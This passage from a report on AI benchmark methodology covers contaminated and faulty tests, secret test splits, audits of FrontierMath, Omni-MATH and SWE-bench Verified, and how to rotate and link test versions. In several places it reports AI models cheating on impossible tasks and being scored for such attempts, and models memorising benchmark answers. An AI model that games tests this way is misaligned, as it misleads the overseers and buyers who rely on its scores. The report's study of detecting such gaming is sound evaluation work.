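Gardner and colleagues object to adversarial collection for this reason, and wrote their contrast sets without using models to select items. They accept trying a model on a few early examples to see which kinds of change are worth the effort. But an organiser who doesn't use a model may spend a lot of time writing items that every system solves, which can't distinguish the leading systems from each other.

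A sensible compromise is to use several models from different vendors to select the items, then leave those models out of the ranking. This reduces the bias but may not remove it, because a newer model from the same vendor may share its predecessor's weaknesses.

Critics also object that items chosen for difficulty may look nothing like real use. Defenders can reply that these items are meant to find failures, which can be serious even when rare, and not to estimate how often customers will encounter them. This reply is fair as long as nobody presents the score as an everyday success rate, which the organiser would need a random sample of ordinary tasks to estimate.

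### How fixtures stop working

A published fixture can become training data. Publishing a template is worse, because a vendor can use it to generate unlimited practice questions. Keeping a few variants secret may not help much, since the experiments with Olmo 3 showed that training on half of a benchmark can raise scores on the other half.

Such training may improve a model's answers to the published cases without fixing the underlying weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions from a harder version of GSM-Symbolic, which adds one condition to each question. The model's score on other questions of that kind rose slightly, but its score on questions with two extra conditions fell. The experiment used one small model, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

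Good results on a familiar trap are therefore ambiguous. The two Claude models that never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment may be reliable in general, or their training may have included similar contradictory tests, whose design had been public for about a year. An unfamiliar kind of trap would help distinguish these explanations.

Other fixtures fail because they penalise reasonable behaviour. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a detector that flagged every model for inspecting the installed software during one task. The task was to repair a fault in the build system, so inspecting the software was part of the task. When a fixture flags every system, the organiser should first suspect a fault in the fixture. Asking a few competent people to attempt each fixture before release would reveal many of these mistakes.

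### Which fixtures to keep secret and how to report them

| Fixture | What to publish | What to keep secret or renew | How to report the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | The method and a few examples | The templates, with new values each round | The drop in score, beside that of reference systems |
| Impossible tasks | The instructions and the rule for counting violations | The tasks | Violation rate, with undisclosed violations shown separately |
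| Randomised key | The questions and the drawn answers | The other valid answers | Ability score, with a flag if the system beats the ceiling |
| Repeated inputs | The procedure and the permitted margin | Which inputs repeat, and when | Pass or fail, as a condition of entry |
| Items that models fail | The selection method and the models used | Unused items | A separate score, without the selecting models |

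Generating new test items works best when a program can also produce the correct answers. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes private tests built from research papers published in the latest six months. A program removes sentences from a paragraph, and the model has to put them back in the right places. The original paragraph is the answer key, so nobody has to write one. But new papers may be harder or easier than old ones, so comparing scores from different rounds requires reference systems.

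Fixture results should normally stay out of the headline score. Suppose a benchmark has 450 ordinary tasks and 50 impossible ones, and awards a point for each impossible task on which a system doesn't cheat. System A solves 80% of the ordinary tasks and cheats on every impossible one, so it scores 72% overall. System B solves 72% of the ordinary tasks and never cheats, so it scores 74.8%. A buyer who sees only the combined scores can't tell that A is more capable or that A can't be trusted with a faulty test.

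The way cheating is scored can also change a headline result greatly. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when attempts to cheat counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. All three estimates were highly uncertain, and METR had little confidence in any of them. An organiser with results like these should publish all three.

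## Checking, correcting and retiring a secret test

Keeping items secret stops vendors from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors in the items. Penfield Labs could find 99 wrong answers in LoCoMo's answer key because anyone could read the conversations. Only the organiser and the people it lets in can check a secret test, and they have usually approved those items already.

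### The correction of FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. OpenAI has most of the problems and solutions, but other outsiders could read only 12 samples.

The first repairs of 2026 were to two problems from Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisers found the faults in January. The scoring code for one problem was wrong, so they re-marked the saved answers and credited five versions of OpenAI's models with solving it. The other problem was misstated, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. The cut-off saved money, but it may have lowered a weaker model's score by about 2 points, the value of one problem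 in 48.

Epoch AI then used AI to help review the whole benchmark. In a notice dated 11 May in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores once people had checked them. Version 2 followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

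| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final share is higher than the one-third reported in the May notice, so the later work added more faults than it dismissed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. This pattern is expected when answer keys are wrong, because every capable system usually loses the same marks.

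The old scores were still a misleading measure of how much mathematics the models could do. If the faulty problems were impossible to pass, a perfect system would have scored only about 57% on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%, the record reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, would then mean it had solved almost nine in ten of the sound problems. This is an upper bound on the effect, since some faulty problems may have been passable.

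On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Only 41 of the Tier 4 problems are private, so 88% means it solved 36. On the day it came out, the repaired Tier 4 therefore had only five problems left to measure further progress.

### Omni-MATH, a benchmark that anyone could check

Omni-MATH's 4,428 olympiad problems are public, so Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) could audit them without permission for *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as either impossible to solve from the information given or impossible to mark against a fixed answer. Of those 247, 115 ask for a proof, which the judge can't compare with a short reference answer.

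One problem is to find the perimeter of "the figure shown", but it includes no figure. GPT-5 responded with a request for the figure, and the judge marked that response wrong. Another problem is to find the smallest positive integer that appears nowhere in the problems of a certain 2023 contest. Nobody could work that out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 answered correctly, so it probably had access to them.

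Some mistakes remained after two readings, partly because the audit did not cover the answer keys. The benchmark's original judge and a newer one, GPT-5 mini, disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these and found 11 wrong or incomplete keys and three badly posed problems. In the remaining cases, the original judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. On the hardest problems, the original judge scored three of the five models 7 to 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and the other two 2 to 4 points higher. Switching to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place.

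Omni-MATH's 14.6% and FrontierMath's 42% are not comparable, because many of the Omni-MATH edits only tidied the formatting. The more useful difference is that Ballon and colleagues published their revised problems, so anyone can check and dispute the edits, whereas outsiders cannot check Epoch AI's 135 corrections.

### Auditing a private split

An organiser can reduce this dependence on trust without publishing the test. AgentFairBench, which tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only their names change, has a private split that outsiders can partly check. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public manifest that lists the number of items, the mix of subjects and difficulty, the rules for building items, a hash of each item and a hash of the whole file. According to the paper, a third party can use the manifest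 to confirm, without seeing any items, that the split existed before any entry was scored, has the stated mix and has not been swapped since.

Hashes can establish the dates and the absence of changes, provided that an outsider kept a dated copy, since the organisers control their own website. They can't establish the mix. Nobody can tell from a hash whether an item is an easy loan application or a difficult medical case, so someone has to open the file. A fuller audit would extend the scheme as follows:

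1. Before the first entry, the organiser publishes the manifest and a few sample items, and deposits a copy of the manifest with an outside archive.
2. An auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and works on the organiser's machine, so that no copy of the items leaves it.
3. The auditor recomputes the hashes and counts the items of each kind.
4. Experts solve a random sample of items without seeing the answer key, then compare their answers with it.
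5. The auditor re-runs some entries and compares the scores with the published ones.
6. The auditor publishes the number of items checked and errors found, but not the items.

The sample in step 4 can be small if errors are common. With faults in 42% of problems, a random sample of ten would include at least one faulty problem 99.6% of the time. Recognising the fault is harder, since FrontierMath's original reviewers missed these faults. Rarer errors need a bigger sample. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of items are wrong has to check about 60 and find no mistakes.

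Morla and colleagues accept that their manifest does not show whether the items are any good, so they asked one practitioner in each field to rate the profiles. The practitioners agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. The agreement rates by field imply 24 hiring, 12 lending and 12 medical profiles, the same numbers as in the paper's own experiments, so this review may not have covered the private split. The clinician did find a design fault in the medical task, which asked for a yes-or-no decision even though triage decides who is seen first and does not turn patients away.

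The paper's leaderboard gives each score one of three labels. A score is "verified" if the maintainers have re-run the system on the private split, "trace-only" if they have only recomputed the score from saved decisions, and "self-reported" if they have done neither. Trace-only checks give no protection against gaming. Every score in the paper is self-reported, including the team's own, so the private split has not yet been used to verify any of them.

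The scheme's canary string has a weakness too. Every private item contains the string, but the team also published it in its code repository, so a model could learn it without seeing any items. Publishing only a hash of the string would avoid this.

### Private content and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that organisers should keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. They define content as the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching outputs to the key and the method of combining scores. They define design as the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that the benchmark measures it.

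Keeping a test's questions private prevents memorisation and gives vendors reason to prepare more broadly. If the test's design is public, outsiders can notice, for instance, that a test of general intelligence mostly rewards recall of facts. Truong and colleagues cite the SAT, the American college admission test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They argue that AI tests need tighter secrecy, because people remember few questions while an API receives every one in full.

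Organisers should publish the scoring rule even if they keep the test itself secret. Outsiders cannot write a blind re-implementation without knowing how the organisers match answers and combine scores. Truong and colleagues worry that vendors will tune to a known rule, as they may have done with Chatbot Arena's public rating formula. But publishing the rule is fairly safe if it rewards only correct work, which organisers can check with adversarial fixtures.

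Some researchers want everything public, arguing that any hidden part favours insiders and that organisers should deal with contamination by continually adding items. Others would hide nearly everything, because they value an uncontaminated score more than one that outsiders can reproduce. FrontierMath's undetected errors support the first group, and the fate of public programming tests supports the second. An audited private test with a public design addresses much of both complaints, although researchers still can't study individual failures.

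The case for secrecy is weakest when the tester sells to the companies it tests. Scale AI sells training data to model developers and also ranks models on private tests in its SEAL programme. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble the test tasks, which would raise clients' scores even if no test item leaked. They give no example of this happening, and Scale publishes its methods, but outsiders can't rule it out because they can see neither the training data nor the tests.

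Vendors can also pay a test's organiser directly. Epoch AI discloses that xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but signed no confidentiality agreement and had no control over publication. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, in a run where network faults affected eight of the 48 problems, so the payment evidently did not secure a favourable result in this case. An organiser that takes such fees should disclose them beside the score and charge every vendor on the same terms, whatever the result. It should also keep staff who write clients' training data away from the test.

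### The international network's guidance

In 2026, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union issued guidance for outside evaluators through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends benchmarks with private questions or answers to reduce contamination. It also advises evaluators to read test items where they can and to check whether leading models' scores are already too close for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Evaluators should number each version of a test, report uncertainty, and keep full logs of both the tested model and any judge. The logs of a secret test contain its items, so they need the same protection.

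Evaluators should also tune their prompts and settings on items that don't count towards the final score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. On a 300-item benchmark, that leaves 60 to 90 items for the final evaluation, and a score of 70% on them would have a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points. The guidance sensibly adds in a footnote that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage.

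The advice to read the items is hard to follow when the organiser keeps them private, and the document does not resolve this problem. It also does not cover building tests or interpreting results, so it is more useful for choosing a benchmark than for correcting one.

### SWE-bench Verified and the signs that a test is spent

In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 programming tasks and kept 500 to create SWE-bench Verified. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark on 23 February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault.

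OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task had not asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

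The 59.4% error rate applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks still make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks. A system that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

A contaminated model can exceed that limit. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a feature added in a later version of the software. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Because GPT-5 might have revealed the answers in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model had memorised.

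The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals' models look better than they are. The evidence against OpenAI's own model makes the withdrawal more credible, but OpenAI still chose when to abandon a test that its competitors were using. An organiser can avoid that suspicion by announcing the conditions for retiring a test before the first entry.

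| Sign that a test is spent | How to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The best systems are level near the highest possible score | Compare their scores with the standard error, leaving out faulty items | Add harder items or retire the test |
| Most remaining failures come from faulty items | Have experts examine the items that the best systems fail | Correct the items and re-score every system |
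| Systems meet requirements that the items don't state | Look for passes on items with unguessable requirements | Retire the exposed items |
| Scores fall on new items of the same kind and difficulty | Run some reserve items beside the old ones | Replace the old items |
| Vendors have received too many items or scores | Log every time an item or score leaves the organiser | Retire items at a limit set in advance |

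A replacement benchmark is not necessarily better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026 after its second audit. In that audit, AI agents and engineers separately examined 286 suspicious tasks. The agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. AI makes such reviews much cheaper, but people should still check the tasks it passes as well as those it flags.

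### Rotating items and linking versions

An organiser can replace a secret test gradually instead of abandoning it all at once. With 800 secret items, for example, the organiser could swap 200 every six months, which gives each item two years of use. The organiser should remove leaked or faulty items immediately, and the others in random order.

The organiser can then publish the retired items with their answers so that outsiders can check them. Because these items were retired at random, they are also a fair sample of those that remain. If outsiders find 10 wrong keys among 200 retired items, the error rate in the remaining items is probably between 3% and 9%. The drawback is that vendors get 200 more practice items of the same type.

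First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, uses new problems in every batch. First Proof (2026) reports that five systems attempted ten problems between 2 and 5 October. Thirty experts graded the solutions on 8 and 9 October, and the organisers published the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs on 14 October. The next batch is due in January 2027. Replacing the problems each time leaves little time for leaks, but it makes progress hard to measure. The best system solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch. The new problems may have been easier, and even if they weren't, the increase of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 17 points.

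The simplest way to link two versions of a test is to run old models on the new version. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI did this for a selection of notable models. If a vendor has withdrawn an old model, the organiser needs items that appear in both versions.

Suppose model A scored 70% on the old version of the test, including 74% on the 150 items shared with the new version. Model B scores 62% on the new version, including 79% on the shared items. B's overall score is lower because the new items are harder, but it leads by 5 points on the shared items. If the two results are treated as independent, that lead has a standard error of 4.9 points, so 150 shared items are too few to establish it. With 600, the standard error would be 2.4 points.

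Vendors have also had the most time to see the shared items. If some have leaked, newer models will score too high on them, and the organiser will overestimate how hard the new items are. The organiser should drop any shared item on which recent models have improved far more than on the other shared items.

In a few fields, organisers can do without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) asks systems to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in the proof-checking language Lean. There is no key to leak or contain mistakes, though someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean. Each problem can no longer serve as a test once anyone publishes a proof. So far, the benchmark hardly separates the leading models, since GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

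### No leaderboard without an audit trail

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings on both programming benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. This makes old scores hard to reinterpret. A model that solved 405 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified may have solved 97% of the 418 tasks not found faulty, or 89% if 31 of its passes were on faulty tasks.

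Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the organiser did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would report separate scores for that part and the rest.

The organiser of a secret test can't describe an item's unstated requirements without revealing part of the item, but it can number the items and publish a verdict on each, such as "item 212, answer key corrected in June". It should not publish each system's mark on each item while the items are in use, because those marks would give vendors far more to tune on than a single total.

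Ganhotra would apply the same norm to vendors' internal benchmarks, which are now common in launch announcements. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but it didn't describe the tasks or give any rival's score. A buyer can't use such a figure to choose between vendors, and has only OpenAI's word that it measures an improvement.
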